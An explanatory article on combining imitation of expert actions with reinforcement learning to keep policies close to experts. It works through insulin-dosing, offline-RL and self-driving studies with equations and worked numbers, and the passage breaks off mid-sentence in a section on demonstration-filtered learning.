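# Combining supervised learning and reinforcement learning to keep a policy close to expert actions

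## What expert actions and rewards each teach a policy

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. Machine learning has two main ways to produce one from data. Supervised learning fits the policy to examples of what an expert did in each situation. Reinforcement learning lets the policy act, scores the results with a numerical reward, and shifts the policy towards actions that lead to higher rewards. Many researchers use both on the same policy, usually because they want it to do better than the expert over the long run without taking actions that no expert would accept. Applications include walking robots, drug dosing and language models.

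An "expert" here is any person, controller or model whose actions the learner should stay close to. The expert need not be very good, and some papers call it a "supervisor" instead.

### The basic terms in one case

A doctor may adjust a hospital patient's insulin from day to day. Too little leaves the patient's blood glucose high, which does damage over years, while too much can push it dangerously low within hours. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, a system for this task built from the hospital records of 12,981 people with type 2 diabetes. It provides a concrete example of each of the basic terms.

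The *state* is the information used to choose an action. In RL-DITR it summarises the patient's history: age, diagnoses, laboratory results, drugs, and glucose readings at seven points in the day from before breakfast to bedtime. The *action* is the insulin dose, from 1 to 40 units. The *policy* maps states to doses, and it can be a simple rule. One clinical rule that Wang and colleagues used for comparison sets long-acting insulin from the morning glucose reading. It cuts the dose by 2 units if the reading is under 80 mg/dL, leaves it unchanged up to 109, and adds 2, 4 or 6 units for progressively higher readings. RL-DITR uses a neural network instead. A policy can also be random, with a probability for each dose. This matters for learning because a policy that always gives the same dose in the same state never produces evidence about other doses in that state.

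The *reward* is a number that arrives after each action. Wang and colleagues computed it from the patient's glucose, on a scale from −1 to 1, with −1 for anything below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L). What the policy should maximise, though, is the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, in which later rewards usually count for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A dose can have a good reward but a poor return if it produces a fine reading at lunch and a very low one at midnight. Wang and colleagues set γ to 0.9. With seven steps to a day, a reading at the same hour tomorrow counts for about 48% as much as one now, and a reading a week away for about 0.6%, so the return mostly reflects the next few days.

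The return is unknown at the moment of dosing because the later readings have not been taken yet, so a *critic* predicts it. The critic may estimate V(s), the expected return from state s if the current policy continues, or Q(s, a), the expected return after action a in that state. The *actor* is the policy itself, which chooses the action. Rosenstein and Barto (2002), in *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture*, point out that keeping the two separate lets one correct the actor directly with an expert's examples, without first estimating their value.

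The critic learns from its own surprises. After each step it compares the value it predicted with the reward that arrived plus the discounted value of the next state s′. The gap is the *temporal-difference (TD) error*:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Suppose the critic predicts a return of 2.0 for this morning's patient. The actor gives a dose, the next reading is low enough to earn −1, and the critic values the new state at 1.5. With γ at 0.9, the TD error is −1 + 1.35 − 2.0 = −1.65. The outcome was worse than predicted, so the critic lowers its value for the morning's state and the actor makes that dose less likely in that state. A positive error would raise both. If the critic is accurate, the TD error equals, on average, the action's *advantage*, which is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state.

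### A correction and a score

Suppose the actor proposes 9 units on a morning when the doctor gave 12. The *supervised signal* is the actor's error, a dose 3 units too low. This error has a direction and a size, and training can start reducing it at once. For numerical actions, it is usually measured by the squared error, here 3² = 9. For a choice among separate options, the usual measure is cross-entropy, which grows as the actor gives less probability to the expert's option. Training on this signal alone is called *behaviour cloning*.

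The *evaluation signal* for the same morning might be a reward of 0.2, or a TD error of −0.4 from the critic. Either number scores only the 9-unit dose, so we can't tell from it whether 8 or 12 units would have been better, or whether 9 was already the best dose for a difficult patient. The doctor's dose of 12 units, however, is in the record regardless of what the actor proposes.

Rosenstein and Barto give the example of a child learning to throw a ball to a parent. The child gets a score, which is whether the ball arrives, and a correction, which is the parent's demonstration of what went wrong with the last throw. In their account, the score is what improves the skill, while the correction provides a standard that keeps performance at a certain level in the meantime.

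Barto and Dietterich explain in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* that anyone can turn a supervised task into a reward task by giving more reward for a smaller error, though it is hard to see why one would, since the result is a harder problem. The reverse conversion does not work in general, because a reward does not specify the correct action. The states the learner faces also depend on its own earlier choices, so there is no fixed set of situations to label in advance.

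### What copying leaves out

A policy that copies an expert perfectly also copies the expert's mistakes. Wang and colleagues criticize supervised methods in medicine for this reason, since those methods assume that the doctor's choice is the best one. Their comparison of doctors suggests that the choice of expert matters, because junior doctors missed the dose recommended by a panel of specialists by 1.46 units on average and senior doctors missed it by 0.95. Rosenstein and Barto give a starker example from a simulation in which the expert is a controller that always steers a ship straight at its goal and ignores the current. The controller arrives in 1,111 seconds, and a policy that only copied it would not find the best possible route, which takes 536.6 seconds.

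The usual error measures add further problems. Squared error penalises a dose 3 units too high as much as one 3 units too low, though an overdose is the more urgent danger. Where doctors split between 6 and 14 units for similar patients, squared error pulls the actor towards 10, which none of them chose. Supervised learning also minimises the average error over the situations in its data, so errors in rare emergencies count for little, however serious their consequences.

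A policy that copies expert actions can also drift into states that the examples don't cover. Barto and Dietterich describe a car that learns to steer from examples of a good human driver, which include only the positions that a good driver gets into. Sooner or later the copy makes a mistake and the right wheels leave the road. No example covers that position, so its next action may well make matters worse. A copy that is right 99.99% of the time in the expert's own states can still crash, and longer tasks leave more room for errors to compound. Similarly, competent doctors' records include few patients who have had a gross overdose of insulin, so a policy cloned from those records has few examples to follow after it gives one.

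More data can help here. ALVINN, an automated-driving project of the early 1990s, added artificial examples in which the car was far off the road. But this only works if someone knows how to recover, and when a patient is in an unusual state, there may be no one who does.

### What rewards cost

A learner with rewards gets its information from the situations its own policy leads to. In Barto and Dietterich's driving example, crashing into a ditch brings a large negative reward. The learner comes to avoid the actions that led to the crash, and later also avoids the edge of the lane, where crashes start. It is also not limited to the expert's level. Barto and Dietterich cite TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s. Human experts changed how they played certain positions after studying its policy.

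A learner that relies on rewards has to try bad actions. Barto and Dietterich treat this as a point of logic, not a defect of particular algorithms. Someone looking up a name in a telephone directory can stop on finding it, because the name is recognisable by itself. Whether a dose is the better of two depends on both doses, so, they write, "it is logically necessary to examine the inferior alternative." To learn that 30 units is too many for a certain kind of patient, the learner needs cases in which a real or simulated patient of that kind received 30 units. One case will rarely be enough, because glucose also changes with meals, illness and many other things.

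Early in training, the critic's predictions are little better than guesses, so the scores it gives the actor are least reliable when the actor is worst. Rosenstein and Barto expect an expert to help most during this period. The reward can also be too narrow. RL-DITR's reward depends only on glucose, whereas a doctor may hold back a dose because the patient is frail and lives alone.

Wang and colleagues dealt with the trial-and-error problem by building a simulated patient from the records and letting the policy experiment on it, so that a bad dose would harm no one. However, the simulation's glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L in the internal test, which is a large error for a target range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L. A policy trained on such predictions can learn doses that are wrong for real patients.

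### Whose actions the learner learns from

Much of the argument over risk turns on where the learner's experience comes from.

*On-policy learning* uses actions that the current policy has taken. In *Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine*, Daskalaki, Diem and Mougiakakou (2016) designed an early example for type 1 diabetes, an actor-critic that uses each patient's measured glucose to adjust their daily background insulin. The policy sets a rate, and the resulting glucose profile determines the next adjustment.

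*Off-policy learning* uses actions from another policy, such as an expert's or an earlier version of the learner's own. *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* (Taku, Gupta and Singhal, 2026) uses a deep Q-network for insulin dosing. A neural network estimates Q(s, a), and the policy takes the dose with the highest estimate. Deep Q-networks usually store past steps and keep learning from them long after the policy that produced them has changed.

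*Offline learning* is off-policy learning from a fixed record, with no new interaction. GLUCOSE, the system in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, learned insulin dosing from the records of 5,228 patients. In internal testing it had an average reward of 0.0, against −1.29 for the clinicians, but the figure for GLUCOSE is an estimate because the system did not treat anyone in that test. In offline methods generally, when the record holds few or no examples of a dose, the critic's value for that dose is close to a guess. Researchers call the resulting mistakes *extrapolation error*. A policy that chooses the dose with the highest value will tend to choose doses whose value the critic overestimates.

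### Three meanings of "low-risk"

Papers in this area often describe a method as safe or low-risk without saying which of three things they have in mind.

One standard is that the learner takes few harmful actions during training. RL-DITR does well by this standard because it experimented on a simulated patient.

Another claim is that the finished policy takes few harmful actions after deployment. Wang and colleagues tested this on 16 hospital patients for up to five days each. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, and the share of time with glucose below 3.9 mmol/L was 1.2% on the first day and 1.3% on the last. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the trial was small and had no comparison group, and the results reflect the doctor's judgment as well as the policy. The treating doctor could reject any recommendation and accepted 90.2% of them.

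The remaining meaning is a small departure from expert practice. On past records, RL-DITR's doses differed from the clinicians' by an average of 1.10 units at the hospitals that supplied the training data and 1.20 units elsewhere. This is the easiest of the three to measure, because it needs only records, but it is also the least direct. An average difference of 1.10 units can include a few very large ones, and it does not show who was right when RL-DITR and the clinicians disagreed.

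### Three designs and four disputes

Researchers have combined the two signals in three main ways. A *joint actor* trains on both at once, with a supervised weight w that ranges from pure reinforcement learning at w = 0 to pure imitation at w = 1. RL-DITR is one example. *Critic-weighted imitation* also copies the expert's actions, but gives more weight to those the critic rates higher. A *guardian* is a separate component that can change, replace or block the actor's action before it takes effect, as in Benbrahim and Franklin's 1990s walking robot.

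Supporters of these designs disagree on four points:

- whether training one actor on both signals gives better results than leaving the actor to its rewards and having a guardian correct it;
- whether the learner should have both signals from the start, or copy the expert first and turn to rewards afterwards;
- whether on-policy learning carries less risk because the learner pays for its own exploratory slips, as in the textbook example of a walk along a cliff, or off-policy learning does because it can use records of what others did;
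- whether closeness to an expert means low risk at all, when the expert may be wrong and the copy imperfect.

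## The case for training one actor on both signals

The simplest way to use both signals is to add them and train a single actor on the sum. Each update then moves the actor partly towards what the expert did and partly towards what the critic rates highly, and the finished policy runs without the expert. The main argument for this design is that the two signals tend to have different weaknesses. Expert actions help most early in training, when the critic's estimates are poor, and in common situations, where there are plenty of examples. Rewards help most where the expert is mediocre or examples are scarce.

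Joint training also allows both signals to be imperfect. Rewards correct the expert's mistakes, and the expert's examples show much of what makes an action acceptable, so the reward does not have to specify it.

### The joint objective

Training adjusts the actor to maximise

$$(1 - w) \times \text{return} \;-\; w \times \text{supervised loss}$$

The critic's estimate Q(s, a) usually stands in for the return. SRL-RNN, a system for recommending drugs to intensive-care patients, uses this form. Other methods put a single coefficient on one of the two terms, which is equivalent. For example, an objective of λ × return − loss corresponds to w = 1/(1 + λ).

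For numerical actions the loss is the squared error. Suppose that in some state the expert picks action 1 and the critic's value is a quadratic with its peak at 3. The actor then maximises

$$J(a) = -(1-w)(a-3)^2 - w(a-1)^2$$

and the best action is 3(1 − w) + w. With w = 0.5 that is 2, halfway between the two. If the critic is right, this is a good bargain. The expert's action has a value of −4 and the compromise has a value of −1, so the actor gets three quarters of the possible improvement while going only half the distance.

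If the critic is wrong and its peak is at 9, the same weight gives action 5. The supervised term pulls the action towards the expert's but does not limit how far away it can be, so a larger error in the critic moves the actor further away. If the true peak is still at 3, action 5 is no better than the expert's, and a critic with its peak beyond 9 would make the actor worse than the expert. A larger w reduces the effect of the critic's errors but also limits how much a correct critic can improve the action. Keeping the action within 1 unit of the expert's despite this error requires a w of at least 0.875, and with that weight a correct critic could move the action only from 1 to 1.25.

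For a choice among separate options, such as which drug to give, the loss is cross-entropy, −log π(a|s), where a is the expert's option and π(a|s) is the probability the actor assigns to it. This loss depends only on that probability, not on how the actor divides the rest among the other options, so it doesn't measure how far a wrong choice is from the expert's. Doses differ in this respect, because 3 units is a worse miss than 9 when the doctor gave 12. Cross-entropy also grows without limit as the probability of the expert's option approaches zero, so the actor never abandons that option completely.

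This is still a weak guarantee. Suppose there are two options, w = 0.5, and the critic estimates that the other option is better than the expert's by g. For any g above 1, the best policy chooses the expert's option with probability 1/g. That probability is 50% when g is 2, but falls to 10% if the critic mistakenly estimates g as 10.

The two losses are equivalent in the common case where the actor draws continuous actions from a Gaussian of fixed width, because −log π(a|s) is then the squared error multiplied by one constant, plus another constant.

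### Learning while the expert shares control

Rosenstein and Barto designed their supervised actor-critic for a learner that controls a system while it trains. The expert, which they call the supervisor, both shares control and supplies a training signal. The action that takes effect is a blend:

$$a = k(a_A + a_E) + (1-k)\,a_S$$

Here a_A is the actor's action, a_E is random exploratory noise that averages zero, a_S is the supervisor's action, and k, between 0 and 1, is the actor's share of control. Suppose the actor proposes 9 units of insulin, the noise is +1, the doctor's dose is 12 and k is 0.5. The patient then gets 11 units. For a random policy, k is instead the probability that the actor's action takes effect rather than the supervisor's.

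The same k sets the balance of learning. After each step, the actor's parameters θ change as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big[\,k\,\delta\,a_E + (1-k)(a_S - a_A)\,\big]\,\nabla_\theta \pi(s)$$

The step size is α, the TD error is δ, and ∇π(s) describes how each parameter affects the actor's action in state s. The number in the square brackets therefore determines whether the action rises or falls, and how strongly.

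The term kδa_E is the reinforcement learning part of the update. If an upward nudge led to a better outcome than the critic predicted, δ and a_E are both positive and the action moves up; if the outcome was worse, δ is negative and the action moves down. Other factors, including the supervisor's share of the dose, also affect the TD error, but the nudges go up as often as down, so those effects should cancel over many steps.

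The term (1 − k)(a_S − a_A) is the correction towards the supervisor, and 1 − k has the same role as w. The term comes from ordinary gradient descent on half the squared difference between the two actions. With the doses above and a TD error of −0.4, the bracket comes to 0.5 × (−0.4) × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.3. The upward nudge seems to have gone badly, which contributes −0.2, but the doctor's correction contributes 1.5, so the actor's dose goes up.

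In earlier designs by Benbrahim and Franklin and by Clouse and Utgoff, the supervisor influenced the actor only indirectly, through the actions it imposed and the TD errors that followed. In the same notation, the bracket becomes kδa_E + (1 − k)δ(a_S − a_A), so the TD error multiplies both terms. The same numbers now give −0.8, and the actor's dose moves away from the doctor's because the outcome was worse than the critic had predicted.

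Rosenstein and Barto grant that this is reasonable if you trust the critic more than the supervisor. But there is little reason to trust the critic more early in training, and whenever the TD error is close to zero, the actor learns almost nothing from the supervisor. This is probably the best argument for training the actor directly on the expert's action, as well as using it to intervene.

The actor can lower k to near 0 when it needs help, or the supervisor can set it to 0 if it loses confidence in the actor. A third party can also set k, such as a human operator who switches between the actor and an automatic controller that serves as its supervisor. The value can vary by state, so that the actor has full control in familiar states and very little elsewhere.

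Rosenstein and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning With Supervision by a Stable Controller*, tried the rule on a real seven-joint robot arm. The supervisor was a controller that turned the joints along the straightest path to their target positions, and the reward favoured low effort. Averaged over five runs, the arm used about 20% less effort after 120 trials than under the supervisor alone, but took slightly longer to arrive (4.34 seconds against 4.16).

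However, a reliable supervisor does not guarantee that the blend of supervisor and actor is reliable. For the first 10 to 20 trials, the blend did worse than the supervisor alone. The actor began by proposing no movement, and blending that with the supervisor's commands slowed the arm while it was lifting against gravity.

Using one number for both control and learning causes another problem. When a human operator takes over to correct a single movement, k falls to 0 and the actor learns purely by imitation until the correction ends. Rosenstein and Barto report that these corrections can quickly undo what the actor has learned from rewards. They were looking for ways to weaken the operator's effect on learning without weakening the operator's control of the robot.

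### Joint training on a fixed record

In offline learning, the supervised term limits extrapolation error by keeping the actor near actions whose values the critic has some basis for estimating. This differs from its role when the expert and actor share control, which they cannot do offline because the expert's actions were recorded before training.

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how little they would have to change in an ordinary algorithm to make it work offline. They started from TD3, a standard off-policy actor-critic method whose actor simply maximises Q(s, π(s)), and added a behaviour-cloning term:

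$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda\, Q(s, \pi(s)) - (\pi(s) - a)^2\big]$$

The average runs over the states s and actions a in the record. The only other change was normalising the state measurements. The resulting method is called TD3+BC.

The difficulty is in choosing λ. If actions run from −1 to 1, the squared difference for one action can't exceed 4, but Q can be any size, since it depends on the units of the reward. In the example with the expert at 1 and the critic's peak at 3, multiplying the critic's values by 10 moves the compromise from 2 to 2.8, although the task and the expert are the same as before. Fujimoto and Gu therefore divide by the average size of the critic's values:

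$$\lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\text{mean of } |Q(s,a)|}$$

Here α is a fixed setting, not the step size, and they set it to 2.5. Because the rescaled values average 1 in size, this corresponds to w = 1/3.5, or about 0.29. Rosenstein and Barto had already noted that their TD error might need its own scaling factor for a similar reason.

Rescaling makes a setting more likely to carry over from one task to another, but the pull toward the recorded actions still sets no hard limit on how far the actor can move from them. The average covers all the states in a batch, so large critic errors in a few of them hardly change it. In those states, the actor can still choose actions far from the recorded ones.

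Fujimoto and Gu tested TD3+BC on D4RL, a public collection of recorded data for offline learning, in which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. They used three simulated robots with five records each, ranging from random actions to expert ones. Summed over the 15 records, TD3+BC scored 979.3 and behaviour cloning 595.3. Fisher-BRC, a much more complicated method, scored 974.6, and CQL, which lowers the critic's values for actions outside the record, scored 764.3. Fujimoto and Gu ran the CQL creators' own code but got a lower score than the published results. Training took 39 minutes for TD3+BC, over two hours for Fisher-BRC and over four for CQL.

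The gain over cloning depended heavily on the dataset. Cloning scored 11.4 and TD3+BC scored 79.7 on data from a partly trained walking robot. On expert data for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the scores were almost equal, at 105.2 for cloning and 105.7 for TD3+BC. On random data for the same runner, staying close to a poor "expert" held TD3+BC to 10.2, while Fisher-BRC reached 32.2.

α did not need precise tuning. Values of 2 and 3 gave effectively the same results, but scores on some tasks fell at α = 1 (w = 0.5) and α = 4 (w = 0.2).

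A less prominent result from Fujimoto and Gu may matter more to anyone who wants low risk. They compared each trained policy's worst episode with its average over ten episodes. Policies trained online performed consistently, but with every offline method they examined, including their own, the worst episode fell far below the average. They suspected that the offline policies were reaching states missing from the recorded data and had never had the chance to learn by acting in them. A good average could therefore hide some very poor episodes, and they questioned whether offline methods were ready for safety-critical use.

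These scores are now mostly of historical interest. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) reports that recent methods have largely saturated D4RL when they can use the full records. The objective remains more relevant, and *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts this family of methods among the simplest and most effective for offline learning.

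### Driving with a very simple reward

The most convincing practical evidence for joint training comes from driving. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu et al., 2022), a study led by the self-driving company Waymo, used more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco. Its method, BC-SAC, trains a driving policy in simulation on the return plus a weighted log-likelihood of the recorded drivers' actions. The reinforcement learning part is soft actor-critic (SAC), which also rewards the actor for keeping its actions varied.

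The reward is zero while the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles and the edge of the road, and it falls as the car gets closer to either. It doesn't cover making progress, keeping to a lane or stopping at a red light, so the actor has to learn these from the examples. Being able to leave them out of the reward is an advantage of joint training, because nobody has a satisfactory formula for good driving.

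Lu and colleagues expected imitation to contribute most in ordinary traffic and rewards to contribute most in rare situations, and their results fit this fairly well. They used a separate model to rank scenarios by the risk of a collision or near-miss, and counted a failure whenever the car hit something or left the road. With training on the whole dataset, the actor trained on rewards alone failed in 5.29% of the hardest 1% of scenarios, compared with 9.74% for behaviour cloning. Over all scenarios, cloning did better, failing in 4.35% compared with 6.66%. The actor trained on both signals had the lowest failure rates, at 3.72% on the hardest 1% and 3.35% over all scenarios.

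Every method did better on the hardest scenarios after training on only the hardest tenth of the data:

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenarios | Distance covered, relative to the recorded drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| MGAIL (imitation by practice in simulation) | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| SAC (rewards only) | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| BC-SAC (both signals) | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

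The paper's headline figure of over 38% fewer failures compares BC-SAC with MGAIL on the hardest 1% of scenarios. The reduction is 55% compared with plain behaviour cloning. MGAIL had slightly fewer failures than BC-SAC over all scenarios, but the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs.

The last column is a reason for some caution, because BC-SAC covered only 87.6% of the distance and a car that drives less far has fewer chances to hit something. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance with no major loss of safety, but the failure rates in the table come from the version without that reward.

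The simulated traffic is another limitation. Other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react, so a learner that slowed down where the human had not could be hit from behind. In a sample of 40 BC-SAC failures, 15 were of roughly this kind, compared with 6 of 40 for MGAIL. If real drivers would have braked, these collisions make BC-SAC look worse than it is. But 7 of the BC-SAC failures came from moving into another lane, which neither the reward nor the imitation had prevented. The MGAIL sample had no failures of this kind.

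BC-SAC also fits the description of learning from both signals at every update only loosely, because it alternates between them, with eight reinforcement-learning updates for each imitation update. Lu and colleagues found that ratio by trying different settings, and they list having to choose the trade-off by hand as a limitation.

### Experts who disagree

Squared error averages the actions of experts who disagree, like the doctors split between 6 and 14 units. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) describes the same problem for a robot whose examples pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. A policy with a single peak tends to average the two and may favour the actions in between, which lead into the obstacle. Switching from squared error to log-likelihood doesn't help if the policy is still a single bell curve, as it is in many actor-critic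 methods. This is a serious objection when the goal is low-risk behaviour, because the supervised term itself would pull the actor towards an action that no expert took.

The objection applies to a simple actor, though, not to joint training itself. *Flow Q-Learning* (Park, Li and Levine, 2025) avoids it with flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into realistic samples. In training, the network learns the direction from random points to recorded actions. To produce an action, it starts from a random point and moves it in small steps. Different starting points can then lead to different actions, some to the left of the obstacle and some to the right, with few in the middle.

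Rewards are hard to add to such a policy. To raise the critic's value directly, training has to pass the critic's signal back through every one of the small steps, which is slow and often unstable. Park and colleagues avoid this by training two policies. The flow policy learns only by cloning. A separate actor produces its action in a single step, and learns from both signals by minimising

$$-Q(s, a) + \alpha \,\lVert a - \mu(s, z) \rVert^2$$

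Here z is the random starting point, a is the action that the one-step actor produces from z, and μ(s, z) is the action that the flow policy produces from the same z. The loss is still a squared error, but it no longer averages the experts' actions. If one z leads the flow policy to the left and another leads it to the right, the actor has a separate target for each.

The loss also reflects how far apart actions are, which cross-entropy does not. Park and colleagues show that the loss is never smaller than the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the two policies, which measures how far one policy's actions must move to match the other's.

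Flow Q-Learning reports results on 73 tasks, 55 of them from OGBench, a newer and harder benchmark of simulated movement and manipulation. Over the ten OGBench categories that don't use camera images, the method averages 43.8 out of 100, against 31.0 for ReBRAC, an improved TD3+BC with a bell-curve policy. Behaviour cloning with a bell-curve policy averages 2.9. A version of Flow Q-Learning that passes the critic's signal back through all the steps of the flow averages 28.6, so a more flexible policy wasn't enough to beat ReBRAC without a good way to train it. ReBRAC is clearly better than Flow Q-Learning on a very large maze (26 against 9) and on a set of robot-hand tasks (59 against 52).

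Later work has also used the loss. *Value Flows* (2025) uses it to continue training a policy with new interaction, partly because the loss coefficient lets the user adjust how closely the policy must follow the cloned one.

Flow Q-Learning's actor learns from a copy of the expert rather than from the expert's own actions. *ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) goes back to a single actor. It uses a normalising flow, a network that turns noise into an action in one pass and can also be run backwards to calculate exactly how probable any recorded action is. The same parameters can therefore learn directly from both the critic and the recorded actions. *ReBRAC-v2* rescales the critic's values by their average size, as TD3+BC does.

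On the same ten OGBench categories, ReBRAC-v2 averages 74.8, against 52.3 for the next-best method in the comparison, and comes first in eight of them. Joint training doesn't explain all of this lead. Tarasov and Katzschmann tried about 600 configurations on six OGBench tasks, and they changed the critics and the training procedure as well as the actor. The actor trains on cloning alone for the first 100,000 of a million updates, then stays fixed for 200,000 while the critics learn. When the finished policy acts, it draws 32 candidate actions, adjusts each one slightly to raise its critic score, and carries out the one with the highest score. Even so, the result is good evidence that one actor can learn from both signals without falling behind more elaborate designs.

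Besides the likelihood, its supervised loss surprisingly includes the squared and absolute differences between a recorded action and an action drawn at random from the policy. These terms should bring back some of the averaging, since a draw on the left will sometimes be compared with a recorded action on the right. Yet Tarasov and Katzschmann found that the full combination had the highest average score of those they compared, even after they retuned the weights of the alternatives. They justify it by its results and do not claim that it is optimal in theory. It may work less well where an action between left and right is dangerous.

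### One weight for every state

Any constant w will constrain the policy too loosely in some states and too tightly in others. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* that the best weight differs between tasks, changes during training and depends on the state. The weight can be low where the record has many examples, because the critic's values are fairly trustworthy there, but it should be high where examples are few.

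Finding even one good constant can be difficult. Park and colleagues had to tune theirs for each environment, and Tarasov and Katzschmann chose theirs from 16 combinations. Such tuning is easy when a simulator can score each resulting policy. With hospital patients, it would mean either treating people with several different policies or relying on estimates from the same limited record. Fujimoto and Gu argue that tuning by interaction defeats the purpose of offline learning.

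Luo and colleagues replace the constant with a second network that produces a weight for each state. To train this network, they compare the probability of the recorded action under the current policy with that of an action n standard deviations from the policy's average. The weight for that state goes up if the recorded action is less probable and down if it is more probable. They start with a small n, which keeps the actor close to the recorded actions, and gradually increase it.

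This would help in the example where the critic wrongly peaks at 9. The expert's action is 1, and with w = 0.5 the actor chooses 5. If the policy has a standard deviation of 1 and n is 2, the expert's action is 4 standard deviations away, so the weight rises until the actor is back within 2 units of the expert, at action 3. The pull toward the expert then works more like a limit on the actor's distance from the expert, since a larger error in the critic leads to a larger weight.

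The limit is still not firm, because Luo and colleagues stop adjusting the weights once the condition holds on average over the data, so individual states can still violate it. The rule also depends only on distance, so if 9 really were the best action, the weight would rise just as much and keep the actor near a poor expert.

They address this second problem by applying the supervised term only to recorded sequences with high returns, so that the actor does not learn to imitate poor actions. This works when the good sequences cover most of the situations in the data. When they cover only some, the supervised term does not constrain the actor in the rest, and the critic's values there can become far too high. For such records, Luo and colleagues first train a critic on the recorded actions alone, then use its estimates to pick out good actions wherever they occur.

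## The case for imitating only the actions the critic approves

Luo and colleagues use a critic to pick out the recorded actions worth copying, but their actor also learns from rewards. Other researchers train the actor by imitation alone and use the critic to weight each expert action. Their main argument is that a critic is more reliable when it only has to rank the expert's own actions, because its training data covers all of them. An actor trained to maximize the critic's estimate can run into extrapolation error.

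### The TD error as a gate

Benbrahim and Franklin's rule is an early version of the idea. In it, the TD error multiplies both the noise term and the correction towards the expert. These terms sum to the difference between the executed action and the one the actor proposed. If the outcome is better than the critic predicted, the actor moves towards the executed action, and if it is worse, the actor moves away. Rosenstein and Barto suggest viewing the expert under this rule as an additional source of exploration, much like the random noise.

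Suppose the actor's share of control, k, is 0.5, the noise is 0.4, the expert's action is 1 above the actor's and the TD error is −2. The action that takes effect is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 above the actor's proposal. The plain joint rule multiplies only the noise term by the TD error, so it gives −0.4 + 0.5 = +0.1, a small step towards the expert. The gated rule multiplies both terms, so it gives −2 × 0.7 = −1.4, a much larger step away from the expert.

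If the critic is accurate, the second answer has some merit, because an action close to the expert's has just turned out badly. But the evidence comes from an action above the actor's proposal, and the rule moves the proposal lower, where no action has been tried.

Rosenstein and Barto's objection, that the critic deserves little trust early in training, is more serious. They ran their ship-steering simulation with the plain rule, but it shows how easily an untrained critic could mislead the actor. The reward is −1 per step until the ship arrives, without discounting, and the critic starts with a value of −1000 for every position. The first TD error is therefore −1 − 1000 + 1000 = −1, wherever the ship goes. The gated rule would begin by pushing the actor away from a supervisor that always reaches the goal.

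### From a penalty to a weight

Modern methods avoid this reversal by giving every recorded action a weight that is never negative. A poor rating from the critic makes an action count for less, but doesn't push the actor away from that action.

The most common weight follows from an objective that resembles the joint one. In each state, the policy π should have a high average advantage without moving far from the expert's policy μ:

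$$\max_\pi \; \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,A(s,a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence. It is zero when the two policies match, and it grows as π moves probability to actions that the expert rarely takes. The constant β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) starts instead from a fixed limit on the divergence, with β as the multiplier that enforces the limit, but in practice it also sets β to a constant.

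To find the best policy, set the derivative with respect to each π(a|s) to zero while keeping the probabilities summing to 1. The logarithm of π/μ must then equal A/β plus a constant that is the same for every action in that state, which gives

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\;\mu(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z(s) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. With β = 1 and three possible actions, the calculation looks like this:

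| Action | Expert's probability | Advantage | Weight | Probability × weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Third | 0.1 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The second action becomes more likely than the expert's most likely action, which still keeps a large probability. Lowering β to 0.25 would raise the second action's probability to 0.96, and raising β to 10 would leave the policy close to the expert's, with probabilities of 0.59, 0.32 and 0.09.

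An action that the expert never takes keeps a probability of zero, whatever the critic's estimate. Even if a mistaken advantage of 10 produces a weight of about 22,000, that weight is multiplied by zero. A joint loss based on squared error can give such an action a probability above zero.

The barrier does not limit actions that the expert takes rarely. If the critic wrongly gave the third action an advantage of 5, its probability would jump from the expert's 10% to 91%. The critic also has the fewest examples of rare actions. In a hospital record, these actions could include a dose that a tired doctor entered by mistake.

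The expert's probabilities are usually unknown, but the method does not need them. To fit a network to π*, it is enough to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{record}}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right)\log \pi(a|s)\right]$$

This is behaviour cloning with a weight on each example. Suppose the expert visited the state above 100 times and took the three actions 60, 30 and 10 times. Multiplying each count by its action's weight gives 60, 81.5 and 3.7, which are in the same proportions as the new probabilities.

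*Critic Regularized Regression* (Wang, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) shows that its version of the method keeps to recorded actions in the tabular case, where each state-action pair has its own entry. A fitted network can lose some of this protection. A Gaussian policy has no such guarantee, because it averages the actions of experts who disagree, and the average may be an action none of them took.

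### A yes-or-no filter

The simplest weight is 1 or 0. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks with the help of 100 human demonstrations. Their actor learns from both signals, but the imitation loss applies only in states where
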